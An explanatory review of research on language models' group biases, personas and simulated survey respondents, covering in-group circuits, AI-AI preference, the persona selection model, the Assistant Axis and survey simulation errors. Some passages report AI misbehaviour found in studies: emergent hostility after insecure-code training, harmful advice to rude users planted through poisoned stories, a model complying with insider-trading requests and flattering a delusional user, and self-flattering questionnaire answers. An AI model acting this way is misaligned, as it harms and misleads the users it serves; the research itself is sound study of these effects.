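There is some evidence that models process solidarity and hostility separately. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) examined the internal connections of four older open models. They estimated how much the tone of the next word would change if they replaced a connection's signal with the one from a prompt that used a meaningless string, such as "abc", instead of the group's name.

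The 300 connections that mattered most for positive in-group sentences had a 76 percent overlap with the 300 that mattered most for negative out-group sentences in GPT-2 Small, and a 33 percent overlap in Llama 3 8B. This partial overlap could help explain how post-training can reduce hostility toward out-groups while leaving solidarity with the in-group in place.

Disrupting the top 1 percent of connections in Llama 3 8B cut the bias score by 36 percent, compared with 10 percent for connections chosen at random, but it also badly damaged the model's general language ability, so it is not an easy repair. Finding the connections also does not show that the model has a motive, and Prama and colleagues explicitly make no claim that a model has a social identity.

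### Do models prefer text by other models?

A model's in-group could be other AI systems, with humans as the out-group. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested this with choices an assistant might make for a user. They gathered human-written descriptions of 109 products, abstracts of 100 scientific papers and plot summaries of 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. The same models then saw one human and one model version, without being told who wrote them, and chose which product, paper or film to recommend. Each pair appeared in both orders, because some models tend to pick whatever comes first.

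Thirteen research assistants made the same kind of choice, also without knowing who wrote the texts. The table gives the share of choices that went to the item with the model-written text.

| Item and writer of the model version | Chosen by people | Chosen by models |
|---|---|---|
| Product, GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Paper, GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Film, GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Product, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
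| Paper, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Film, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

Models might prefer model-written text because it is better, so their choices need to be compared with people's. People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, so quality may explain part of the models' preference there. For products, people mostly chose the human version, while the models overwhelmingly chose GPT-4's. Only six people judged each type of item. Such a small panel is unlikely to explain a 53-point gap, but the smaller gaps are much less certain.

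Laurito and colleagues treat people's preference as a plausible upper limit on how much of a model's preference real quality could explain. This is the weakest step in their argument, because a model may take in details that a person skims past, such as a complete list of features, and those details can be a good reason to recommend a product. They acknowledge that their design can't fully rule out this possibility.

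### Kinship or style

Even if the preference is real and unjustified, it could be a taste for a certain kind of prose, regardless of who wrote it. One way to check is to see whether each model prefers its own writing to that of other models. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyzed Laurito's data to test this, which was possible because the same five models did both the writing and the choosing.

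The method tests whether a model chooses its own text more often than would be expected from that text's appeal to all judges and the model's general preference for model-written text. In an invented example, models choose model-written text 70 percent of the time on average. Every judge chooses GPT-4's text 10 points more often than the average model's text, and GPT-4 as a judge chooses model-written text 5 points more often than other judges do. GPT-4 should then choose its own text 85 percent of the time, and only a higher rate would count as favoring itself. The reanalysis detected no such favoritism. The models preferred model-written text in general, whichever model had written it.

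Models' shared taste for AI prose could still reflect loyalty to AI as a class, and labels are a better test of that. *The human-authorship halo*, a 2025 study, gave models pairs of literary passages, one by a person and one by an AI. Models chose the AI passage 49.7 percent of the time without labels, 39.6 percent with correct labels, and 62.7 percent with the labels swapped. Calling the author "an award-winning AI" hardly helped. The AI label made models less likely to choose a passage, the opposite of what we would expect if they were loyal to AI. The nearly even split without labels also suggests that the taste for AI prose depends on the genre, and may be stronger for sales copy than for literature.

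Other experiments find that models prefer AI, or themselves. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026), models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms, but then tended to delegate predictions to the algorithm even when the humans had performed better. The models may not have been favoring their own kind, since they could have learned from human writing that algorithms usually predict better. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports strong self-preference across 72 experiments, and telling the models to be neutral did not change it in five of six follow-up tests.

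When models grade answers, much of the apparent self-preference may be error. A model that can't tell which answer is right will sometimes pick its own wrong answer, just as it would pick someone else's. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies and attributed an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference to this kind of uncertainty, though some remained. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models favored their own answers more when they identified those answers as their own. This doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, because the answers a model recognizes may be the ones most typical of its style.

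Style therefore explains Laurito's results better than favoritism toward a model's own identity, though such favoritism remains possible in other settings. A seller whose listing an AI assistant passes over loses just as much in either case. Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", in which people have to pay for AI writing help to be considered at all. Hiding the author's identity would help against identity-based favoritism but not against a preference for style.

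### Dividing points with humans

*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) adapted Tajfel's minimal-group experiment for 64 agents running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each agent divided points between two others by choosing one of 13 columns. Column 7 gave both about the same number of points, and lower columns gave more to the first recipient and less to the second. When the recipients came from different groups, the first was always from the agent's own group.

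When both recipients belonged to the same group, the agents chose near the middle, averaging between columns 6.5 and 6.9. When one recipient came from each group, the agents shifted toward columns that favored their own group. The average column was 4.67 when the other recipient lost about twice what the group member gained, 4.17 when the loss equaled the gain, and 2.84 when the loss was about half the gain.

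That last figure overstates the role of the group. In this version, column 1 gives the two recipients 19 and −14 points, a total of 5, while column 7 gives both −2. An agent could favor its own group there and also raise the total. The version with the double loss is better evidence, since favoritism reduces the total from 0 in column 7 to −9 in column 1, and the agents still leaned that way. (The choice cost the agents themselves nothing in any version, which makes favoritism easy.)

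When Wang and colleagues told the agents that everyone in the other group was human, the favoritism disappeared. Mixed pairs averaged 6.73, 6.72 and 6.95, not significantly different from pairs within one group. The researchers suggest that the model has learned a norm of treating humans fairly, which applies when it believes it is dealing with them. The model may also have recognized that a biased answer to a question about AI and humans would look bad.

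The experiment is a poor test of whether AI agents treat one another as an in-group, because their profiles described them as pupils at a boarding school. The favoritism in the first condition was therefore between groups of imaginary schoolchildren. A better test would tell each agent that it is an AI and keep the group labels the same, changing only whether the recipients are people or programs.

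## How a model takes on a persona

The agents that favored their imaginary classmates did so because a few lines in their prompts described them as boarding-school pupils. Models can take on a persona so easily because predicting text involves predicting the people who write it.

Suppose a model has to continue a film review. In an invented example, half of all reviewers are harsh and half are kind, and the next word is "dreadful" 20 percent of the time for harsh reviewers and 1 percent for kind ones. With no other information, the best probability for "dreadful" is 10.5 percent. If the review opens with "What a waste of an evening", which harsh reviewers write nine times as often as kind ones, there is a 90 percent chance that the writer is harsh. The best probability for "dreadful" then rises to about 18 percent. In general,

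*P*(next word | text) = Σ *P*(author | text) × *P*(next word | author, text)

where the sum runs over all the kinds of author who might have written the text. Nobody tells the model who the author is, but its predictions improve if its internal numbers keep track of clues. A persona prompt supplies a very strong clue. *How does reinforcement learning affect models*, a forum post, explains the idea with three invented authors, rude Larry, polite Bob and clever Alice, and warns that a real model probably has no separate compartment for each.

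To continue a story plausibly, a model also needs some representation of what each character knows and wants. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) gave the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself. The model had David write a lukewarm reference.

A base model can work as a crude assistant if its prompt looks like a transcript in which someone helpful answers questions. In 2021, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, did this by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. After post-training, the helpful character appears by default, so the samples are no longer needed.

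### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic named this account the persona selection model, crediting the idea to several earlier writers. The model holds that a language model learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. It also holds that this character's traits explain most of what an AI assistant does.

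Some of the evidence for the persona account comes from odd side effects of training. When researchers trained a model to insert security flaws into code, it also began expressing a wish to harm people. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 19th century. On this account, training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of person who would give it. A person who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious, and a person who uses archaic bird names is more likely to live in the 19th century.

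This explanation is easier to give after seeing the result than before. Most insecure code probably comes from carelessness rather than malice, so the theory could also have explained the first model staying friendly. A follow-up experiment provides stronger evidence. Researchers trained a model on the same code but changed the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code, and the model did not become broadly hostile. The theory predicts this difference, because writing insecure code on request is no evidence of malice.

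Marks and colleagues also point to behavior that nobody would have trained on purpose. Claude has written about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and while running a vending machine business it told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. A human character would naturally say such things. But assistants also make mistakes that few people would make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the limits of the underlying model, which they compare to an author whose character repeats the author's own factual error. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since humanlike behavior counts in its favor and strange behavior doesn't count against it.

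The remaining evidence comes from inside the models. Researchers can find patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts. Many of the patterns active when the Assistant is sarcastic or secretive, for example, are also active when the model reads about people with those traits. Artificially strengthening such a pattern brings out the trait in the Assistant. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotions are as easy to detect in the internal activity of base models as in their post-trained versions. Both results suggest that post-training mostly reuses what the model learned from text. However, Marks and colleagues warn that reused patterns may be easier for researchers to interpret, in which case the evidence would overstate how common reuse is.

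Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter summary of the post, says that one of two points on which the researchers are less confident is whether the theory is complete, or whether post-training also gives the model goals that don't belong to any character. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to finish a user's sentence about a coin toss. If the coin landed heads, the Assistant would get a harmless probability problem, and if it landed tails, the Assistant would have to help poison a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds. Post-training had therefore changed what the model wrote even when it was not writing the Assistant's lines.

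The other uncertainty is whether the theory will stay accurate as companies do more post-training. Marks and colleagues did not find it less reliable during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they describe this as an intuition rather than a measurement.

### Selecting a character or reshaping it

Critics of the theory focus on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. *How does reinforcement learning affect models* argues that a small amount may look like choosing a more careful or helpful character, but a large amount favors any strategy that earns rewards, even one no person would use. The post's main evidence is that a model's written reasoning can become hard for people to read under heavy reinforcement learning. If training only moved the model from one human-like character toward another, the reasoning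 should still look human.

A commenter on another forum post, *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, suggests this could happen once training rewards reasoning that is better than almost any human's. The parts of the model that learned to predict people would then contribute less to the rewarded answers, and training would weaken them relative to newer parts. Another commenter replies that training also rewards focus and diligence, which the model learned from human writing, and that a character built up this way should mostly persist.

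Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, used reinforcement learning to train one model on grade-school math problems, rewarding it for correct answers. Its score on a test of staying in character fell slightly, from 3.19 to 3.06. When they repeated the training with a randomly chosen persona in each prompt, the score rose to 3.41 instead. The experiment doesn't show what happens in much longer commercial training.

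*Story Imprinting* (2026) presents a different problem for pure selection. Researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people asking for and giving advice. In 100 of the stories, the helpful character responded to an insult with subtly harmful advice. When the researchers then tested the model in ordinary conversations, it gave harmful advice in 16 percent of those where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. The Assistant learned this behavior even though the stories contained no AI and no direct evidence about the Assistant's character.

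The trained Assistant picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled it. In another set of stories, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters started talking about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. The Assistant showed the helpful character's habit about 50 percent of the time and the dismissive character's about 10 percent. Characters in the original training text are unlikely to have had the bee habit, so the model seems to have attached a new habit to an existing type of character.

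The researchers then used this effect to find out who the Assistant resembles. They wrote stories with a blank for the name of a university and filled it in only at the end, for example on a character's cup or sweatshirt, so the characters differed only in their university. The Assistant adopted the quirks of characters from universities such as Harvard and MIT 49.6 percent of the time, compared with 21.7 percent for characters from less selective ones. Moral views transferred too. When the characters from elite universities argued for putting future generations first, 54.8 percent of the model's free-form answers took that side, compared with 21.1 percent when those characters argued for people alive today.

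The researchers suspect that the Assistant resembles graduates of elite universities because, for instance, it is an expert on many technical topics. The model might instead give more weight to prestigious sources, although the researchers cite earlier work in which a source's credibility made little difference. Each story also referred to the university five to eight times, which is unnatural. Still, the results are some evidence that the default character, which has no stated background, is closer to some social groups than to others.

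### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character in the internal activity of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, which the researchers treated as a position in space. They had each model play 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each role, using five prompts per role. They discarded answers that didn't fit the role, then averaged the positions for each role and for the model answering as itself.

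The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average of all the roles to the default Assistant. Roles such as reviewer and consultant are at one end, and characters such as bards and ghosts are at the other. The researchers also left out the default Assistant and looked for the direction along which the roles differed most. In every model, this direction was close to the Assistant Axis. So the difference between assistant-like and other characters seems to be a major part of how these models represent character in general.

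The axis also affects base models. When Lu and colleagues pushed the activity of two base models toward the Assistant end, the models more often completed "My job is to" with the work of a therapist or consultant, and less often with a religious purpose. This fits the persona selection model well, since the base models had never learned to be an AI assistant.

The researchers had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns to see what moves a model along the axis. Coding and writing help kept the models near the Assistant end, while conversations that resembled therapy or dealt with whether AI is conscious moved them steadily away. The largest departures followed messages in which the user disclosed emotions, demanded that the model describe its experience, or asked it to write in a particular voice. Bounded tasks, such as producing a checklist, and technical or practical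 questions kept the model in place.

A model's position depends much more on the user's latest message than on where the model was before. That message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell, but for only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of insider information and complied with several unethical requests. After a few ordinary questions about how to research investments, it returned to the Assistant's usual range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the trials.

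Distance from the Assistant end is a risk factor for harmful answers, but is not harmful in itself. The correlation between a model's position and its later rate of harmful answers was moderate, at 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

Lu and colleagues limited the drift with a method they call activation capping. If *h* is the model's current position, *v* is the axis (scaled to length 1) and *τ* is the lowest value allowed, they replace

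*h* with *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − *τ*, 0)

where *h*·*v* is the position along the axis. If *τ* is 5 and the model is at 3, the formula moves it up to 5. If the model is at 6, nothing changes. They set the limit near the Assistant's typical value and applied it in several layers at once.

Without the cap, prompts that told the models to play a harmful character got harmful answers 65 to 89 percent of the time. Capping reduced the number of harmful answers by nearly 60 percent in Qwen and Llama, with no loss on tests of math, knowledge, following instructions and emotional intelligence. That figure may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers used the same tests to choose the best of many settings. Capping also helped in long conversations. An uncapped Qwen told a simulated user with growing delusions, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind", while the capped version gave more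 guarded answers. In the insider-trading conversation, a capped Qwen still played the broker, but it suggested ethical alternatives or refused the requests. The results may not carry over to current products, because none of the three models was among the strongest available and the tests did not use written reasoning.

### Assigned identities and reasoning

Assigning a model an identity can change how well it answers, as well as its tone. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave four models 19 personas, such as "a physically-disabled person" and "a lifelong Republican", and tested them on 24 sets of questions in subjects including math, law and medicine. When asked directly, ChatGPT-3.5 denied that disability affects mathematical ability. But when it answered as a physically disabled person, its score was on average 33 percent lower than when it answered as an able-bodied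 one. In 58 percent of its errors under the disabled persona, it declined to answer, often citing the disability. The other errors were ordinary wrong answers, which a user would have trouble tracing to the persona.

One of the prompts told the model to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". That could explain why a model playing a kindergartner would fail at algebra, but it doesn't explain the result for disability, because the able-bodied persona came with the same instructions. Asking ChatGPT-3.5 to avoid stereotypes hardly helped. GPT-4-Turbo, the least affected of the four models, did significantly worse on at least one set of questions under 42 percent of the personas.

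Later tests found smaller gaps. In *From Single to Societal* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on a set of hard science questions differed by at most 2.2 percent between personas of different genders. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026), a study by a different team, described the user without assigning the model a persona. For example, a prompt said the model was helping an Indian woman with a programming problem. With these descriptions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's programs were correct on average 1.54 percentage points less often than with a neutral prompt. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, did 3.4 to 5.7 percent better with each of the 18 descriptions.

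A stereotype about any one group can't easily explain an improvement for every group. In that model, having a description probably matters more than whom it describes. *Principled Personas* (2025) found that even details such as a name or a favorite color often lowered performance, including in the largest models. A drop in accuracy under a demographic persona is therefore weak evidence of stereotyping unless a comparable persona from another group does better.

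Personas that concern ability can still greatly affect a model's accuracy. Oh and colleagues tested their model under 16 personas, including scientists, tradespeople and people with different levels of education. Before extra training with random personas, its accuracy on a set of harder math problems ranged from 28.6 percent under the worst persona to 46.0 percent under the best. The training narrowed the range to between 41.0 and 48.6 percent. Telling a model that it is an expert does not reliably improve its answers. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) cites work in which expert personas made models worse at retrieving knowledge but helped with some other tasks.

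### Political personas and unusual ones

A model given a political persona can show motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome. In a 2025 study, Saloni Dash, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues gave eight models political and demographic personas and tested them on tasks from earlier experiments on people. In one task, the model had to work out from a table of numbers whether a gun-control measure had reduced crime. Models with a political persona were up to 90 percent more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their assigned side. Models with personas were also up to 9 percent worse than those without at telling true headlines from false ones. Prompts designed to remove the bias mostly failed.

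The 90 percent figure is the largest effect in the study, not a typical one. A model also doesn't need a motive to produce this result, since a model that predicts what a partisan would write should get the table wrong in the same places as a partisan. Models don't always reproduce human motivated reasoning, either. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) reran four political experiments on models and found that their answers did not follow the human pattern.

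Models find it harder to play people whose views are unusual for their group. In 2024, Andy Liu, Mona Diab and Daniel Fried used survey data to identify such combinations, for example a political liberal who wants more military spending. They told models to write statements as these people. The models were 9.7 percent less likely to express the assigned view than when the view was typical of the group, and they sometimes wrote the stereotypical opinion instead, even though the prompt had stated the opposite. Models with post-training based on human preferences followed the personas better overall, but expressed a narrower range of views. (How well such personas stand in for real survey respondents is a separate question.)

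Models also assign identities based on personality. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), researchers had models invent people with particular personality scores. When they set the scores to an extreme, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented more LGBTQ+ and non-binary people, although the prompt gave no reason to. The study raises the concern that models connect these identities with psychological problems.

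### Personality questionnaires

Researchers often assess a model's character by giving it a questionnaire written for people. The most common kind measures the "Big Five" traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The respondent rates statements such as "I get stressed out easily".

People tend to make themselves look good on such questionnaires, and so do models. In a 2024 study in PNAS Nexus, Aadesh Salecha and colleagues varied how many of the questions a model saw at once. When a model saw more questions, which made the personality test easier to recognize, its answers shifted toward desirable traits, such as more extraversion and less neuroticism. GPT-4's scores moved by 1.2 human standard deviations, enough to take an average person to about the 88th percentile. The shift was smaller but still present when the researchers reversed the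 wording of the questions, so a habit of agreeing with every statement could explain part of it but not all.

The same model can therefore appear to have two different personalities depending on the length of the questionnaire. Even a stable score may not reveal much about what a model will do. *The Personality Illusion*, a 2025 study by Pengrui Han and colleagues, compared models' questionnaire answers with their behavior on tasks that measured tendencies such as risk-taking and flattery. Post-training made the answers more consistent, but they did not reliably predict the behavior. Giving a model a persona changed how it described itself in the expected direction but had little or no consistent effect on its behavior in the tasks.

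## Simulated survey respondents and the groups they misrepresent

Survey researchers and market-research companies use personas to save time and money. Instead of interviewing a thousand people, they give a model a thousand persona prompts and record its answers. A model used this way is called a simulated respondent.

The procedure starts with a set of demographic profiles, usually from a real survey. The researcher turns each profile into a persona prompt, asks the model the survey question, and compares the simulated answers with real ones. A company that simulates a survey to avoid paying for a real one has no real answers to compare, so it has to rely on comparisons that others have made.

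Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, introduced the method using GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. They took participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, and wrote a first-person backstory for each, with sentences such as "Racially, I am white." GPT-3 then completed the sentence "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers recorded the probability it gave each candidate.

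The backstories are meant to correct for the skewed mix of people who write on the internet. The predicted share of votes for a candidate is

Σ *P*(vote | backstory) × *P*(backstory)

where the sum runs over all the backstories. Without them, a model would in effect use the mix of people in its training text. Argyle and colleagues used the mix in a representative survey instead. The other term still comes from the model, so the method works only if the model correctly predicts how each kind of person votes.

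GPT-3's choice matched the participant's own vote in 85 percent of cases for 2012, 87 percent for 2016 and 89 percent for 2020, although its training text ended in 2019. The match was 97 percent for strong partisans but only 53 to 62 percent for independents, which is not much better than chance. The backstories included the person's party and ideology, which makes these figures less impressive. The predicted vote shares were off by 1.3 points in 2012, 4.5 in 2016 and 6 in 2020, and the last two errors would be serious in an election poll. Argyle and colleagues claimed only that the method reproduces the answers of groups, not of individuals.

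### Opinions without a persona

A persona prompt shifts a model away from the answers it would give anyway, so researchers also study these default opinions. Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, put questions from 15 US polls to nine models without giving them a persona. They compared the probability a model gave each option with the answers of 60 demographic groups, and scored the match as

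1 − *W*/(*N* − 1)

where *N* is the number of options and *W* is the average number of steps that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. A perfect match scores 1. If a question has four options and the answers have to move one step on average, the score is 0.67.

The base models came closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's post-trained models came closer to people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. The differences between groups were modest. One post-trained model, text-davinci-003, scored 0.72 for its match with liberals and 0.66 for its match with very conservative people. A bigger problem was that it typically gave more than 99 percent probability to a single option, whereas people in any group disagree with one another. All nine models were a poor match for people who were 65 or older, widowed,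 or frequent attenders of religious services. Telling a model which group to represent generally improved the match slightly.

Some of this lean persists in newer models even when they are given a detailed persona. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) built personas from 31 facts about each of 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then used these personas to answer 15 questions that the same people had answered. On average, both models' simulated participants were less religious than the real ones, more worried about climate change, more supportive of reducing income differences and far more interested in politics. About 20 percent of the real participants were "not at all interested" in politics, compared with 0.1 percent of the simulated ones. The models do not share a single set of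 opinions, however, since Gemini's simulated participants were less trusting of other people than the real ones and GPT-5-mini's were more trusting.

Larger models do not necessarily represent people better by default. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, gave seven models questions from the World Values Survey. When given no persona, the larger Llama and Qwen models matched people's answers less well than smaller models from the same families.

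### An outsider's picture

People seldom mention their own race or disability when they write, so text that names a group is often written by outsiders. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson suspected that models therefore learn how outsiders imagine a group (*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, 2024, later published in Nature Machine Intelligence).

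To test this, they recruited 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities. Some answered open questions as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. Four chat models, including GPT-4, answered the same questions under persona prompts, 100 times for each group. The researchers then used six measures of wording and meaning to see which set of human answers the models' answers resembled more.

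One question was what it is like to have a given identity in American society. Four models and six measures gave 24 comparisons for each group. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. White people may rank so high because they rarely remark on their own race, while others do.

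On political questions, the models were closer to outsiders in 32 of the 48 comparisons for non-binary people and 27 of the 48 for people with impaired vision, but in only 15 of the 48 for White people. GPT-4, answering a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border. The persona made little difference when the models judged whether a message was offensive, and the problem did not appear.

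Wang and colleagues also found flattening, meaning that a model portrays the members of a group as more alike than they are. The models' answers were less varied than people's for nearly every group and measure. When the researchers placed the answers on a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-4 usually covered only three points. Under the non-binary persona, the models often wrote about people ignoring their pronouns as if everyone in the group used the same ones, though one real participant used both "he" and "they". The researchers tried raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, but GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

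### Exaggerated differences between groups

A benchmark from July 2026 seems to contradict this. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, had four models answer questions from the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. They measured how much of the variation in answers a person's group explains:

explained share = variance between groups / (variance between groups + variance within groups)

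A share of 0 means knowing someone's group doesn't help predict their answer, and a share of 1 means the group determines it. When the question was whether it is better for men to work and women to look after the home, political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in real Americans' answers and 60 to 69 percent in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5 percent for people and up to 67 percent for models.

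Chen and colleagues describe this as the opposite of flattening, but a model can make the members of each group too similar and also place the groups too far apart. In an invented example, two groups of equal size answer a question on a ten-point scale. The real groups average 4.5 and 5.5, with a variance of 2.25 within each group. Each average is 0.5 from the overall mean of 5, so the variance between groups is 0.5², or 0.25, and group membership explains 0.25/2.5, or 10 percent, of the total variance. The simulated groups average 4 and 6, with a variance of 0.5 within each. The variance between groups is now 1, and group membership explains 1/1.5, or 67 percent, of the total variance.

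Flattening alone would also have raised the share. If the simulated groups had kept the real averages of 4.5 and 5.5, the share would have been 0.25/0.75, or 33 percent. A high explained share therefore doesn't prove that a model has moved the groups apart. But Chen and colleagues also measured the gaps directly and found them too large. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median gap between the highest and lowest groups was 2.3 times the real one on the US survey and 2.5 times on the World Values Survey.

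Suchecki and Florès separated the two errors in their European data. The table gives each kind of variation as a percentage of the total variation in real people's answers.

| Variation in answers | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable from the profile | 19.2% | 61.7% | 46.8% |
| Not predictable from the profile | 80.8% | 25.5% | 14.7% |
| Total | 100% | 87.2% | 61.5% |

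The profile affected the models' answers two to three times as much as it affected people's, and the models' answers lacked most of the variation found among people with similar profiles. Running the same persona several times did not restore that variation. In GPT-5-mini, the differences between runs amounted to only 12 percent of the unpredictable variation in people's answers.

This makes simulated respondents poor substitutes for particular individuals. Chen and colleagues compared the models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. The table was right 58.9 percent of the time on the US survey, and no model beat it. On the World Values Survey, it was right 38.8 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 25 percent for models that gave a single answer. A lookup table needs real answers to the same question, so it can't replace a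 simulation of a new question. But the comparison shows that having a model play a person added no useful information about that person.

Zhong and colleagues found that in 81 percent of cases, GPT-5.1's answers for a person were closer to the typical answers of that person's group than the person's own answers were. They call this stereotyping, but it is not always a mistake, because the best guess about a stranger is usually near the group's typical answer. It becomes a problem when someone treats a thousand such guesses as the answers of a thousand people.

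### Which stage of training causes the errors

Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to the basic training objective, which they say rewards a model for producing the most likely text. This explanation is doubtful because a model predicts best when it reproduces the real proportions, as in the nurse example. All four of their models had also gone through post-training, so their experiment can't show that the basic objective is responsible.

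*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 questions about the economy. In one task, the models answered in simulated interviews as particular kinds of people, such as a Republican, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's options. In the other task, the models directly estimated the percentage of people who would choose each option. The table shows the average share of answers that would have to change to match the real distribution.

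| Model family | Interviews, base | Interviews, post-trained | Estimates, base | Estimates, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 26.3% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 21.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.8% | 37.2% | 27.8% | 28.5% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 27.4% | 42.7% | 22.3% | 18.5% |

Assuming an even split across the four options would have given an error of 27.1 percent. The post-trained models did much worse than this in interviews, which is how most people use simulated respondents. The base models did about as well as the even split, although their errors tended to fall on neighboring options. Claude Opus 4.6, which made only direct estimates, had an error of 14.2 percent.

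The base models also shrank the differences between groups to about 70 percent of their real size, while the post-trained models roughly doubled them. Post-training therefore seems to be a major cause of the exaggeration. All the matched pairs were fairly small models, and the questions covered only one topic. Outside researchers can't repeat the test on the strongest models because the companies that make them don't release the base versions.

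### What helps, and how much

The simplest improvement is to ask the model for the probability of each answer instead of having it role-play a respondent. On the US survey, Chen and colleagues scored the difference between simulated and real distributions, where 0 is a perfect match. Asking for probabilities gave scores of 0.01 to 0.02, compared with 0.06 to 0.09 for single answers. The models still exaggerated the differences between groups.

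The wording of a persona prompt also affects how a model portrays a group. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine kinds of prompt in five open models. The models stereotyped less when the prompt presented the persona's background as interview answers, or used a name such as "Ms. Garcia" instead of "a Hispanic woman". Wang and colleagues similarly found that names usually brought a model's answers closer to what Black participants wrote about themselves. Names helped less for White personas, and they cannot convey some traits, such as impaired vision.

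Zhong and colleagues replaced the list of demographic facts with a conversation that revealed them gradually. The share of people for whom GPT-5.1's answers were closer to the group's typical answers fell from 81 to 32 percent. Although the model's answers became less stereotypical, they also matched the individuals' own answers slightly less well.

Simulated answers also depend on how the prompt is written, which is a weakness. Reversing the order of the options changed about 10 percent of the Claude models' answers to the US questions, while asking the same question again changed 1 to 3 percent. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, found that measurements of how personas change a model's answers often become unreliable when the prompt's wording or the model changes. A researcher could therefore try several setups and keep the one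 that gives the expected result. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate human data* (2025) examines this risk for choices such as the model and the amount of demographic detail.

Simulating people from richer profiles has produced both the most encouraging results and some of the most disappointing. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026), a paper from a company that builds simulated audiences, reviews several attempts. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and based a simulated respondent on each interview. The simulated respondents matched the participants' survey answers about 85 percent as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80 percent of their answers, the model would get 68 percent right. A later project built "digital twins" from detailed data on individuals, but the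 twins' answers to new material correlated with the real people's answers at only about 0.20.

The two results are compatible because accuracy and correlation measure different things. If 80 percent of people agree with a statement, a model that answers "agree" for everyone is 80 percent accurate but doesn't identify who disagrees. Detailed interviews probably do help, but a model can score high on accuracy even if it has learned little about what makes a person unusual.

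Researchers can also reweight personas, for example by counting extraverts for less if there are too many of them. Dahiya describes a project that did this for the Big Five personality traits and produced a distribution about 32 percent closer to that of real people than the best earlier set of personas had. Reweighting changes the mix of personas but not how each one answers, so it can't undo flattening or an outsider's picture of a group.

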